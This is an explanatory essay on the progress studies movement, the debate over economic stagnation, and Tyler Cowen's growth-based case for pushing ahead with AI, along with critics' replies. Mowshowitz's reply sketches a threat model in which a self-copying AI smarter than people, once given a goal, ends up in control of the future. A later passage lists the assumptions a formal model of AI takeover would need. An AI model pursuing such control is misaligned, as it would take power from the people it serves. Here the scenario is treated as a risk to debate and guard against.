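# The progress studies movement and its stance on AI risk

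## The progress movement and its argument about stagnation

The progress movement is a loose community of writers, economists, company founders and philanthropists who study how scientific, technological and economic progress happens and want more of it. Its name comes from "progress studies", a field that Patrick Collison and Tyler Cowen proposed in The Atlantic on 30 July 2019. Collison is co-founder and chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and Cowen is an economist at George Mason University in Virginia. The movement grew up mostly outside universities, in blogs, magazines, think tanks and grant programmes.

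Until AI became their main dispute, people in the movement worried that technology was moving too slowly. They believed that progress in rich countries had slowed since about 1970, a claim usually called "stagnation", and that better institutions and a culture friendlier to progress could speed it up again.

### The 2019 proposal and its critics

Collison and Cowen used "progress" to mean the "economic, technological, scientific, cultural, and organizational advancement" that has made people much better off in the last two hundred years or so. It has come in clusters, such as Renaissance Florence, northern England at the start of the Industrial Revolution, German and Central European science in the early twentieth century, and Silicon Valley today. If some places are better at producing progress than others, perhaps by orders of magnitude, it is worth finding out what they have in common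 and whether anyone can build such a place on purpose.

The long extracts in New Savanna's *A call for progress studies* (2019) show that Collison and Cowen wanted the field to work out how scientists and their funders ought to behave, not just to understand scientists as an anthropologist would. They called it "closer to medicine than biology" and proposed to judge it by whether universities, funding agencies, companies and governments took up its advice.

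They argued that nobody was already doing this, since the relevant research was scattered across fields. On finding and training talented young people, for example, psychometricians know which tests predict success, sociologists know how networks turn up talent, economists have traced the backgrounds of inventors, and other researchers have studied which statistics predict athletic performance. These researchers don't necessarily attend the same conferences or publish in the same journals, so a funder who wants to know how to pick people has no obvious place to look.

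Academics objected within days. In *Failure Studies*, the political scientist Tom Pepinsky (2019) replied that scholars had been asking and answering the article's big questions for centuries, and that Collison and Cowen had not thought about what a discipline is. He argued that economics became a discipline through a shared set of methods, not a declaration that somebody should study markets, and so credited the modern discipline to Paul Samuelson rather than Adam Smith. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, described the general mood as "righteous indignation" in an August 2019 column for Project Syndicate. She also passed on a remark by Gina Neff of Oxford that the Industrial Revolution had already produced a Progress Studies 1.0 in sociology.

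Cowen was unimpressed by the criticism, and in *We need a new science of progress*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he counted at least nine paragraphs of the fairly short article that dealt with earlier work. Some of the critics also partly agreed with the proposal. Coyle thought Collison and Cowen were "on to something", because universities reward increasingly narrow specialisation and so discourage work across departments. Adam Thierer, a technology policy writer who liked the proposal, made a similar point in Technology Liberation Front's *What is Progress Studies?* (2019). He wrote that the existing disciplines might add up to progress studies if the people in them talked to each other, but he doubted that anyone would find an exact formula for "engineering progress". The complaint about novelty seems right about the questions progress studies asks. It is a weaker objection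 to the proposal to change what funders and governments do, which is the part the movement went on to pursue.

Another objection was about who benefits. *Progress Studies and other Merry-Go-Rounds*, an essay in the history of science magazine Lady Science, asked "Progress for whom?" It argued that Americans have long treated progress as beyond question, and have excused horrors such as experiments on enslaved women as regrettable steps towards a greater good. Coyle argued more mildly that gross domestic product (GDP) leaves out much of what people value, and that a society is not progressing if most of its people feel no progress. Collison and Cowen's definition does not address this objection, because it covers the general rise in living standards but not how the gains should be shared.

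In another objection, which he called only slightly tongue-in-cheek, Pepinsky suggested that the urgent task is to prevent failure, meaning the collapse of the social conditions that let people flourish. He argued that why Rome fell is at least as interesting as why it rose, and that stopping global warming matters more than creating a second Silicon Valley in Singapore. This read as a debating point in 2019, but it seems more persuasive now.

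### Who founded what

Cowen had been making the case for years before the article, and his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation* brought it to a wide audience. He also runs Emergent Ventures, a grant programme that backed several of the movement's first projects. Collison has contributed writing, money and his company's resources. He keeps a public list of friendly and hostile replies to the 2019 article, where he describes it as in some ways a sequel to an earlier essay he wrote with the physicist Michael Nielsen.

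Jason Crawford, a software engineer and start-up founder, came to the subject independently. He began a blog called The Roots of Progress in 2017 to find out where modern living standards came from. He admits that he knew very little at first and had thought steel was invented during the Industrial Revolution. In Riskgaming's *Jason Crawford on The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, a podcast interview from early 2025, he recalled that the Atlantic article led dozens of writers and academics to come forward and say that if there was a movement, they wanted to be part of it. He left the technology industry soon after the article appeared. The blog became a nonprofit in August 2021 and is now the Roots of Progress Institute, which trains writers through a fellowship, supports an online forum and has held a yearly conference since October 2024. Collison and Cowen are its advisers.

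Works in Progress is the movement's best-known magazine. According to its founders' account in *Issue 01*, Sam Bowman and Saloni Dattani, two friends in London, started it in 2019 with an Emergent Ventures grant, and Ben Southwood and Nick Whitaker joined them before the first issue came out in 2020. The magazine became part of Stripe two years later, on terms that it says leave it editorially independent.

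Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney launched the Institute for Progress, the movement's think tank in Washington, on 20 January 2022 with the essay *Progress Is a Policy Choice*. The institute's stated mission is to accelerate scientific, technological and industrial progress "while safeguarding humanity's future". Watney told the economics blogger Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Alec Stapp and Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress*, that the aim of accelerating progress was a direct response to stagnation.

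People who would soon be arguing about AI drew on some of the same donors. EA Forum's *Institute for Progress* lists Open Philanthropy, Emergent Ventures, the Collison brothers and the cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried among the think tank's funders. EA Forum's *The Roots of Progress* lists Open Philanthropy and Emergent Ventures among the backers of Crawford's nonprofit. Open Philanthropy was the biggest funder in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good, often by explicit estimates. Much of that movement gives priority to preventing human extinction.

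### Has progress slowed?

The usual yardstick is growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that remains after economists subtract the contributions of labour, capital and land. If output grows by 10 and those inputs account for 9, the remaining 1 is productivity growth, which economists read as a rough measure of what new ideas added. Because it is a remainder, any error in measuring output or the inputs affects it too.

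Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, gathered the American figures:

| Period | Growth in US total factor productivity, per year |
|---|---|
| 1919–1948 | well over 2% |
| 1948–1973 | about 2% |
| 1973–1995 | about 0.5% |
| mid-1990s to early 2000s | 2% or more at times |
| from the financial crisis to the late 2010s | well below 1% |

The gap between 2% and 0.5% annual growth compounds. At 2%, the same workers and machines produce twice as much after 35 years, while at 0.5% doubling their output takes about 139 years.

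The numbers fit an impression that many people already had. The investor Peter Thiel expressed it as "They promised us flying cars, and all we got was 140 characters." The economist Robert Gordon argued that rich countries got electrification, cars, radio, clean water and antibiotics within a few decades in the early twentieth century, and that nothing since 1970 has changed daily life as much. Cars have become safer and better, but that is a smaller change than replacing horses with cars.

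Cowen and Southwood think the true slowdown is probably worse than the measured one, because GDP excludes unpaid housework. That work was worth about 37% of American GDP in 1965 and about 23% in 2017. As women moved into paid jobs, GDP included their new output but did not subtract the lost cooking and childcare.

Collison and Nielsen tried to measure scientific progress directly rather than through economic data. For their 2018 Atlantic essay, they asked scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries in their own fields, then used the answers to rank the decades. According to the excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), the 1970s and 1980s ranked poorly in physics, and the survey stopped there because the Nobel committee had honoured just three discoveries made since 1990. They concluded, in a passage quoted in ArtsJournal's *We're Spending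 More On Scientific Research*, that science across fields has become less efficient, because important breakthroughs arrive at a near-constant rate while the time and money going into research have grown vastly.

This evidence is only suggestive. Older discoveries have had decades to prove their importance and enter the textbooks, which must give them an advantage in comparisons with recent ones. And if a committee tends to wait before recognizing discoveries, the latest decades will look empty regardless of what happened in them.

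Cowen and Southwood distinguish between measures per person, which have mostly slowed in the richest countries, and measures of the total, which have not. People who talk about stagnation tend to skip this distinction. When they wrote, the world's population of scientists was doubling about every sixteen years, and world output was growing at 3 to 4% a year, faster than in almost any earlier period, largely because China, India and other poorer countries were catching up. So stagnation is a claim about the technological frontier. Someone who cares mainly about how many people escape poverty could consider the same half-century the best on record.

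### The mismeasurement objection

The main counterargument is that the slowdown exists only in the statistics. Google and Wikipedia are free to use, so GDP may miss most of what people get from them.

Cowen and Southwood argue at length against the idea that GDP misses much of the value of free internet services. They say people pay for these services when they buy phones and broadband, much as a diner pays once for a buffet rather than for each dish. Estimates of the missing value are also small. Erik Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh, using the time people spend online, valued free internet services at about $106 billion a year, well under 1% of American GDP.

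The economist Chad Syverson made the strongest case against the objection by calculating how large the unmeasured gains would have to be. If productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace after 2004, American output would have been about $2.7 trillion higher, or roughly 15% of GDP. The technology sector was only 7.7% of the economy in 2004, so to make up the difference, consumers would have to get about five times as much unpriced benefit from information technology as from other goods. Countries with much smaller technology sectors slowed by similar amounts, which is hard to explain if the problem is mismeasured technology. The timing doesn't fit either, since the slowdown began in 1973, long before the web existed.

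Older statistics also missed enormous gains. The price of penicillin, for example, was far below the value of the lives it saved. Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if the errors grew over time, and Cowen and Southwood found no good evidence that they had.

A subtler and stronger version of the objection is that total factor productivity will understate recent progress if ideas increasingly arrive inside equipment and educated workers. When a hospital buys its surgeons augmented-reality glasses, the accounts show more investment and no new idea. A better painkiller that gets people back to work shows up as more labour. Cowen and Southwood accept this, but reply that GDP growth itself has fallen, which counting ideas as investment or labour could not cause. In 2019, several economists, including Hal Varian and Martin Feldstein, still thought the measurement errors mattered. On the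 evidence here, mismeasurement probably explains some of the slowdown but not all of it.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

If the slowdown is real, what caused it? At the movement's 2024 conference the subject that came up most, by the account in Not Boring's *What Do You Do With an Idea?* (2024), was a paper by four economists. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, begin with a piece of accounting:

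growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

Many standard models of growth assume that research productivity is constant. If it is, a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a fixed percentage forever, and a permanent increase in their number permanently raises the growth rate. The four economists tested that assumption in cases where they could measure both the number of researchers and the growth they produced.

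Their strongest example is the computer chip. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law, which means steady growth of about 35% a year. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing total research spending at some thirty semiconductor firms and eleven equipment makers by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. This estimate rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

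Achieving 35% growth took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year, which means it halved about every ten years. Narrower and broader counts of the industry's research give factors between 8 and 26. The version of the paper that Bloom and colleagues (2020) published in the American Economic Review kept the 18-fold figure.

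They found the same pattern in most other areas they studied. For the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Among crops, corn had an especially large decline in research productivity. Cotton is a partial exception, because its research productivity rose slightly when the count includes research on pesticides and other crop protection.

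Of that 41-fold fall, a factor of 23 comes from the growth in research effort, and less than a factor of 2 from slower growth in productivity. So the paper shows that steady growth has needed ever more people, which turns into stagnation if the supply of people runs short, but it is only weak evidence that growth has slowed. The result also depends on Bloom and colleagues' definition of an idea as a proportional improvement, under which going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts the same as going from a billion to two billion. They say a more accurate title would have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

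Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, challenge the inference on different grounds. Bloom and colleagues never observe ideas in these cases; they infer them from growth. Fort and colleagues instead count patents for all American firms over 45 years, and find that patents per unit of research spending have risen, while firms' growth has declined after accounting for their patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a 2025 essay on an earlier version of the work, reports that firms produce three times as many "breakthrough" patents per research dollar as in 1977, meaning patents whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. The essay attributes the decline in growth to markets, where productive firms no longer take business from unproductive ones as they once did, so good inventions spread less.

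Patent counts are an unreliable measure of ideas because firms have become keener and better at filing patents. Cowen and Southwood consider the counts inconclusive for that reason, and they read an earlier version of the same breakthrough index as showing a peak in the 1990s and a decline afterwards. The dispute is unsettled, but it matters to anyone who wants more growth, because the remedy under one diagnosis is more and better research, and under the other it is more competition and fewer barriers to new firms.

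People in the movement have mostly rejected the most pessimistic interpretation of stagnation, that the easy inventions are gone and growth must fade. The subtitle of *The Great Stagnation* promises that America will "(eventually) feel better", whereas Gordon expects the slowdown to last. *Draft for comment*, an essay written for Crawford's site, opens with this contrast. A short post on the movement's forum, *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, accepts that ideas get harder to find but adds that people also get better at finding them. The second effect was stronger for most of history, since the long-run pattern is acceleration. The post treats the last fifty years as the exception that needs explaining, and attributes it only partly to the balance between the two effects.

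### What the movement wanted

The political argument is about that unexplained part. If there are still inventions left to find, then something people did is slowing progress, and they can stop doing it. The strands of the movement disagree about what people did. Crawford named these strands in a 2024 exchange with Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk magazine (Collier and Crawford, in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*).

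Libertarian-leaning members regard growth as a moral imperative and want governments to stop impeding it. "Supply-side progressives", on the left, want the state to get more built; Crawford sees the movement's influence in the "abundance" politics of the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson. Advocates of "American dynamism", on the right, want to revive American industry. Housing reformers, or YIMBYs ("yes in my back yard"), want cities to allow more homes. Science reformers work on "metascience", the study of how to choose, fund and organise research so that it yields more. Ecomodernists think technology and growth will solve environmental problems that others would solve by consuming less.

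The programmes overlap considerably in practice. Crawford's list of common aims includes faster construction permits, a nuclear regulator that approves reactors, a drug regulator that makes medicines easier to develop, and more immigration, especially of the most talented people. He also puts unusual weight on culture. He thinks the public turned against technology in the 1970s and the rules followed, so he wants schools to teach how industrial civilisation works and Hollywood to make films about inventors. It would be hard to prove that attitudes caused the slowdown, and the productivity figures cannot prove it. But the belief matters for what came next, because it makes public fear of technology one of the things the movement exists to fight.

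### Why AI is awkward

AI then emerged as a clear exception to stagnation, and many of the people warning about it were the movement's friends, readers and donors.

On one reading, AI is what the movement had been asking for. If growth needs ever more researchers and the world is running short of them, software that does research would remove the limit. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, explains that if Bloom and colleagues are right, a new era of fast growth requires only more researchers, and perhaps better ones. But if Fort and colleagues are right, new ideas would face the same market obstacles as the old ones. Either way, the movement was likely to care about AI, having spent years lamenting the lack of a great new technology.

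Warnings about AI were harder to fit into the movement's argument. Members often cited nuclear power as a promising technology held back by fear, and even Collier, arguing the other side, called its overregulation in the United States a terrible mistake. People who have learned that history will be inclined to see a call for AI licensing as the start of the same mistake. Crawford also describes progress as fragile. Most inventive periods in history were short and died out, and he thinks the present one needs constant protection. He thinks effective altruists see technology as almost unstoppable, so that a slight delay is the most anyone could hope for. The two views lead to opposite instincts about a pause, because progress that is fragile is easy to stop and may not restart.

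Yet the movement cannot dismiss the danger without contradicting its own principles. Crawford lists humanism among its core ideas, meaning that progress is good because of what it does for people. A technology that killed or disempowered them would fail that test, however impressive it was. The Institute for Progress had put safeguarding humanity's future into its mission statement ten months before ChatGPT came out. Members now have to make the choice described in Pepinsky's jibe about failure studies. They must decide how much progress to put at risk to avoid a disaster, or how much risk of disaster to accept for the sake of progress.

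In 2024, Crawford combined parts of both positions. He wanted thorough testing of AI models before release, monitoring afterwards, and better defenses against pandemics and cyberattacks. He opposed any new agency to approve models and any licensing of chips or training runs. Others in the movement started from the same worry about stagnation but now hold views far from his in both directions.

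## Tyler Cowen's moral case for growth and his view of AI risk

Cowen is on the faster side of this disagreement and thinks the United States should go ahead with AI. His reasons rest partly on the moral philosophy in *Stubborn Attachments*, a book he worked on for about twenty years before Stripe Press, the publishing arm of Collison's company, released it in October 2018. The book's premises seem to support more caution about AI than Cowen has shown, so his case is a good test of whether a moral commitment to growth settles anything about AI.

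### The argument of *Stubborn Attachments*

Economists are wary of calling one outcome better for society than another, because nearly every policy helps some people and hurts others. Cowen looks for a case where the judgement is easy, and in his summary for Cato Unbound (2019) he argues that life in a much richer society is better for virtually everyone. Almost anyone would rather live in Denmark than in Burkina Faso, or in the Denmark of today than the Denmark of 1930. If so, a policy that turns a poor society into a rich one is good, even if it hurts some people along the way.

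What makes a society rich is growth that continues for a long time. Small differences in the growth rate hardly show at first. After four years, an economy growing at 2% a year is only about 4% ahead of one growing at 1%. Over a century the gap becomes enormous:

| Years of growth | Income at 1% a year | Income at 2% a year | How many times richer at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 times the start | 2.7 times | 1.6 |
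| 100 | 2.7 times | 7.2 times | 2.7 |
| 200 | 7.3 times | 52 times | 7.2 |

As an example, Cowen says that if the United States had grown one percentage point less each year between 1870 and 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had the living standards of Mexico.

Cowen's case for growth is much weaker if people who live later count for less. Economists routinely treat a payment due in twenty years as worth less than the same payment now. If human welfare is discounted the same way, at 5% a year, one life today counts for as much as 39 billion lives five hundred years from now. Cowen thinks this is absurd. He defended his view in *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments (BONUS)* (2018), an episode of Conversations with Tyler. Wiblin was from 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit in the effective altruism movement. Cowen gave the example of astronauts who travel close to the speed of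 light and return to Earth in the distant future, having aged only a little. Nobody would say that their lives matter less because the ship was fast. He concludes that the discount rate on well-being should be about zero, though he still accepts discounting for money, as when a firm compares two investments.

Cowen argues that a society should maximise the sustainable growth of "Wealth Plus", a measure that goes beyond GDP to include leisure, the environment and other things that national accounts miss. He would limit this pursuit of growth by near-absolute human rights. Some acts, such as torturing and killing innocent people, are in his view wrong even if they would raise growth forever. He thinks that in practice his theory comes close to ordinary morality, in which people work hard, save, and look after their families and friends.

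The economist Robin Hanson, a colleague of Cowen's, complained in his Overcoming Bias post "Stubborn Attachments" that the theory gives Cowen too many ways to avoid objections. Cowen puts rights above growth without saying which rights, and Wealth Plus includes any good thing a critic might say growth harms. Cowen more or less admits the point about rights, which he calls a placeholder.

A Cato Institute review of *Stubborn Attachments* raises a more technical problem, based on the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that, under plausible conditions, no procedure can combine everyone's preferences into one consistent ranking for society without imposing it on them. The reviewer doubts that everybody could agree on what Wealth Plus contains. In the conversation with Wiblin, Cowen replies that when one society is three to five times richer than another, people agree well enough on which is better,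 as migrants show by where they try to go. That seems right for Denmark and Burkina Faso. It helps less when people disagree about what should go into the measure, and they would weigh a small risk of extinction differently.

### What "sustainable" requires

Wiblin asked why Cowen concentrates on raising the growth rate rather than on ensuring it never falls to zero. Cowen answered that the word "sustainable" already covers this. A policy that speeds up growth for fifty years and then brings down civilisation fails by the book's standard. Cowen writes in the book that the average civilisation has lasted only 400 years, and he treats both raising growth and making civilisation more stable as leading political questions.

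He also thinks growth and stability usually go together. Poor societies get conquered, or collapse in a drought. Cleaner air in Beijing would make Chinese workers healthier and more productive. He expects that if the United States stopped growing, many free countries would fall or become unfree, and its government would cut the science needed to stop an asteroid. Earlier drafts of the book had much more on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. He cut those passages because other authors had covered the subject, but said he had never repudiated the ideas in them.

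A zero discount rate, however, makes extinction look like the largest possible loss. Slow growth leaves future people poorer than they might have been, while extinction means they never live at all. How much worse extinction is depends on how good life can get and how long civilisation lasts. Cowen told Wiblin that technology might make life "twice as good and quite a bit longer", but not a hundred times better.

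If Cowen is right, the population stays steady, and faster growth brings this doubling forward by twenty years, the gain is equivalent to twenty years of the whole world's life at today's quality. If civilisation would otherwise last another 500 years, extinction now would destroy the equivalent of nearly 1,000 such years, so the faster growth would justify accepting an extinction risk of about 2%. If civilisation would last 50,000 years, the acceptable risk falls to about 0.02%.

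According to the Foresight Institute's notes from a session on Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments*, existential risk far outweighs growth over extremely long timescales, and Cowen's model works best for people who share his shorter time horizon. His best guess in 2018 was that humanity would last for centuries, but not for 50,000 years, with an average population of ten billion.

This defence is weak because a calculation of expected benefits has to include the less likely futures, not just the best guess. A 1% chance that civilisation lasts 50,000 years adds 500 years to its expected length, as much as a guaranteed 500-year future would. Cowen reasons this way elsewhere in the interview. He supposes a 37% chance that history is about to run backwards and a 63% chance of continued progress, and says that progress should dominate the calculation because so much more is at stake if it happens.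 By the same reasoning, he should give most weight to the long futures.

Cowen could respond by doubting that anybody can affect the distant future on purpose. He says in the Cato Unbound summary that it is hard to set out to create a concrete benefit even 37 years from now, and that the best we can do is build good institutions. But preventing extinction only requires people to get through the present danger, if there is one, without planning the distant future in detail.

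In 2018, Wiblin suggested to Cowen that going from 4% to 8% growth might not make a society any more stable. Cowen replied that the United States was growing by only 2.7% in a good year and that technological progress had slowed. He saw no sign of growth fast enough to destabilize the country, but he didn't claim that growth could never be too fast. Within five years, he thought circumstances had changed.

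### The essay of March 2023

Cowen published his main statement on AI and existential risk on his blog on 27 March 2023, less than two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Free Press, an online magazine, reprinted it that spring. The essay, *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023), begins with the stagnation thesis. Cowen writes that nearly all living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", protected by American power and untouched by radical technological change. In his view, AI ends that technological stability, and war in Ukraine and tension over Taiwan may end the safety.

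Cowen's next example is the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also helped bring about the wars of religion and, much later, spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw these effects, and nobody at the start of the fossil fuel age foresaw what fossil fuels would lead to. Cowen argues that people can predict the short-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but not its medium-term or long-term ones. He still thinks anyone replaying history would choose to have the printing press.

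He concludes from this that the right attitude to predictions of AI catastrophe is "radical agnosticism", which means regarding every specific scenario as unlikely. He declines to argue on their own terms with people he calls extreme pessimists, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky. He says destruction is easier to picture than a world that holds together in some new way, so people who argue about the future for a long time tend to talk themselves into despair. He does support work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and has paid for some of it through Emergent Ventures.

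Cowen anticipates the obvious objection that nobody would board a plane if they were radically uncertain whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option. The old stability is ending anyway, so the question is whether we get something in return for the upheaval. "We should take the plunge," he writes, arguing that AI promises immense benefits, including help against other existential risks, and that the United States leads for now. If Americans wait, he expects China to build it instead. He thinks an international agreement is out of reach, since governments cannot even revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine.

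### Is uncertainty a reason for calm?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known bloggers among people who worry about AI, answered within days. In his Astral Codex Ten post *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he accused Cowen of reasoning that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander also thought things would most likely turn out well, putting the probability of an AI existential catastrophe at 33%, but he argued that uncertainty is no reason to expect a good outcome.

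He tried three ways of repairing the argument and tested them on an imaginary case in which astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. One repair is to say that catastrophes are rare, so we should assume this one won't happen unless there is strong evidence that it will. But nobody knows how often alien starships, or machines cleverer than people, kill everyone. A hundred major inventions have not wiped out humanity, but earlier human species died out when more intelligent ones appeared. Neither comparison is obviously right, and Cowen gives no reason to prefer the one with past inventions.

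Alexander rejects the argument that extinction is unlikely because it is only one of a hundred possibilities. The aliens in his analogy might instead want to trade, study us, convert us or buy some uranium, but he replies that the possibilities on a list are not equally likely, and that anyone can make an outcome look improbable by inventing more alternatives to it. Finally, he objects to treating whatever nobody has proved as having no chance of happening. He compares this with early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people and took that as a reason not to worry.

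These replies seem to refute the step from "nobody can foresee this" to "a distant possibility". Calling a possibility "distant" is a rough estimate of its probability. If the uncertainty is Knightian, so deep that no one can give a meaningful probability, Cowen can't justify a low one either. He drew a more cautious lesson from ignorance in 2018, when Wiblin asked him about redesigning human personality through genetic engineering and he said that most people should be "deeply agnostic and also somewhat worried".

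Alexander says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, but the result of this rule depends on how the future is divided up. With two outcomes, survival and extinction, extinction gets 50%. If survival is split into a golden age and a muddle, and all three outcomes are treated alike, extinction gets 33%. Alexander criticizes Cowen for changing the probability in the same way, by listing the outcomes differently. Total ignorance doesn't justify any particular probability, so both sides have to argue about how AI systems actually behave, which Cowen was trying to avoid.

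Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger who follows AI closely, went through the essay line by line. He agrees with Cowen about growth in general and about almost every other technology, and he expected good things from GPT-4. His main objection is that a sufficiently advanced AI would be an intelligence that acts, not a tool like the printing press. If people build an AI that is smarter and faster than they are and can copy itself, and someone gives it a goal, he expects it to end up in control of the future. In his view, good outcomes require particular things to go right, while this one doesn't depend on any detailed scenario.

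He adds that people could have made some large predictions about old technologies. Someone who watched early humans master fire could reasonably have guessed that they would come to dominate the Earth at the expense of other animals. That guess would have missed nearly everything interesting about history, but it would have been right about what mattered to the other animals.

This is a better answer to Cowen than Alexander's because it makes a claim about AI rather than only criticizing the logic. It is also easier to dispute, because it relies partly on how few possible minds or arrangements of matter contain anything humans would value. Engineers train an AI on human writing, test it, and discard versions that behave badly, rather than picking one at random from all possible minds. Whether that is enough is an empirical question, and neither the printing press nor fire is much evidence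 about it.

Neither reply answers Cowen's other argument, that refusing is not a real choice. Boarding a dangerous plane can be sensible if the airport is on fire. Mowshowitz accepts the form of this argument and gives numbers that he stresses are only illustrative. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of dying if America builds advanced AI quickly, and a 75% chance if China builds it. Then he says America should perhaps go ahead, but knowing that this is the most dangerous thing anyone has ever done. He also thinks Cowen gives up too easily on slowing down and on agreements with rivals. If everyone must board some plane eventually, he says, there is a strong case for working on aircraft safety first.

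Cowen's argument about rivals depends on the kind of estimate that radical agnosticism rules out. To say that an American AI now is better than a Chinese one later, he must have some view of how dangerous each would be and how much safer a few years of delay could make either. He may be right, but he is judging probabilities, as his opponents do, and has to defend those judgements in the same way.

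### The demand for a model

Cowen has also asked people who fear an AI catastrophe to present their case as a formal model, as climate scientists do for global warming. In the EconTalk episode *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (May 2023), he argued that they need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

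This has some merit. An equation would expose assumptions that can go unnoticed in a long verbal argument. Anyone modeling AI takeover would have to specify, for example, how fast the AI improves, whether other AI systems oppose it, and how many warnings people get before it is too late. The model would then show which of those assumptions produces the disaster. It is also fair to ask people who want to use state power against a technology for more than an intuition.

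A model cannot supply the missing data. Climate models rest on well-tested physics and a long record of temperatures, but there is no such record for machines smarter than people. Economists have built models that weigh growth against extinction, but the results depend on the risks the economists assume. It is also hard to see what model would satisfy a radical agnostic, because if no one can foresee these futures, putting the forecasts into equations won't help. The lack of a good model is a reason to distrust both precise estimates of doom and confident reassurance.

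### The argument from markets

Cowen also asks why people aren't betting against the stock market if they really expect AI to do enormous damage. When they reply that they don't see why they should have to gamble, he says that for someone with their beliefs, betting against the market would be hedging.

He repeated the challenge in *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, August 2026). The journalist Tom Chivers had objected that his median expectation was an economic boom, which would make betting against shares a terrible idea, and that the bad outcome was everybody's death, which would make it pointless. Cowen suggested staying invested and spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options far out of the money. These give their owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price far below the current one, so they are cheap and pay off only in a crash. Cowen thinks most of the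 bad scenarios would include a period of alarm when the owner could cash in before the end. He suspects that people don't buy the puts because, deep down, they don't believe things will be so bad.

Suppose the market prices such an option as if the annual chance of a crash were 2%, so that a crash pays fifty times the stake. Someone who thinks AI adds another percentage point should expect to get back one and a half times their stake on average. So Cowen has a point against anyone who expects a slow, visible slide into disaster. The bet looks worse to someone who expects a boom first, since a boom makes ordinary crashes less likely, and the option pays nothing if the catastrophe is sudden. The winnings also have to arrive while money can still buy something useful.

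The political commentator Matthew Yglesias reported in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026) that the investment advice he gets from people worried about AI safety is mostly bullish. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off well. Some recommend options that pay if the whole market rises sharply. They believe that AI will transform the economy and that it might kill everyone, and for an investor the first belief matters more. People who think AI is a bubble are the ones who ought to bet against the market. The heading "The end times portfolio is long" makes the same point in a 2024 essay reposted in Climateer Investing's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025).

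Cowen replies that shares earn a normal return even if their owner is wrong about AI, so owning them is weak evidence of what the owner believes. That seems fair, but not buying puts is weak evidence too. People can believe in a risk without insuring against it, as many Californians do with earthquakes. And even if everyone worried about AI were a hypocrite about their savings, that wouldn't make AI any safer.

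A more useful test looks at interest rates, because stock prices could go either way. In early 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish pointed out that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise whether investors expect AI to make them rich or to kill them. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow. So do people who expect to be dead. With less saving and more borrowing, lenders can charge more. A standard textbook formula puts the two effects together:

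real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (γ × expected growth)

Here γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. With γ at 1, impatience at 1%, growth at 2% and no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. If investors expect growth of 10%, the rate rises to 11%. If they instead expect a one-in-three chance of extinction over ten years, which is about 4% a year, the rate rises to 7%.

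Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that real rates on long-term bonds were far too low for markets to be expecting transformative AI, good or bad, within about thirty years. Anyone who disagreed could make money, for example by betting that long-term bonds would fall in price.

The argument from interest rates improves on Cowen's because it treats booms and disasters alike. It counts as much against the most optimistic growth forecasts as against the most pessimistic forecasts of doom. But interest rates reflect what investors believe, and probably few of them had thought hard about extinction in early 2023. Rates also respond to government borrowing, ageing populations and many other things, so it is hard to attribute a rise or fall to AI.

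Strange Loop Canon's *Betting on AI risk* points out that a bet on AI catastrophe can pay off before any catastrophe happens, because prices will move as soon as enough other people become afraid. So anyone who thinks the danger is real but sees no profit in betting on it must also think they will never persuade many investors, which would be an awkward belief for someone campaigning to persuade governments.

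### Cowen's view in 2025 and 2026

Cowen has become more impressed by AI's capabilities since 2023. When OpenAI released its o3 model on 16 April 2025, he wrote on his blog that he thought it was artificial general intelligence, the human-level AI that many people had expected to be decades away. But he doesn't seem to have become more worried about its dangers. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes an earlier interview with the magazine The Point in which he said he was "never convinced" by the idea of AI rising up to destroy the world, and his later statements are consistent with that.

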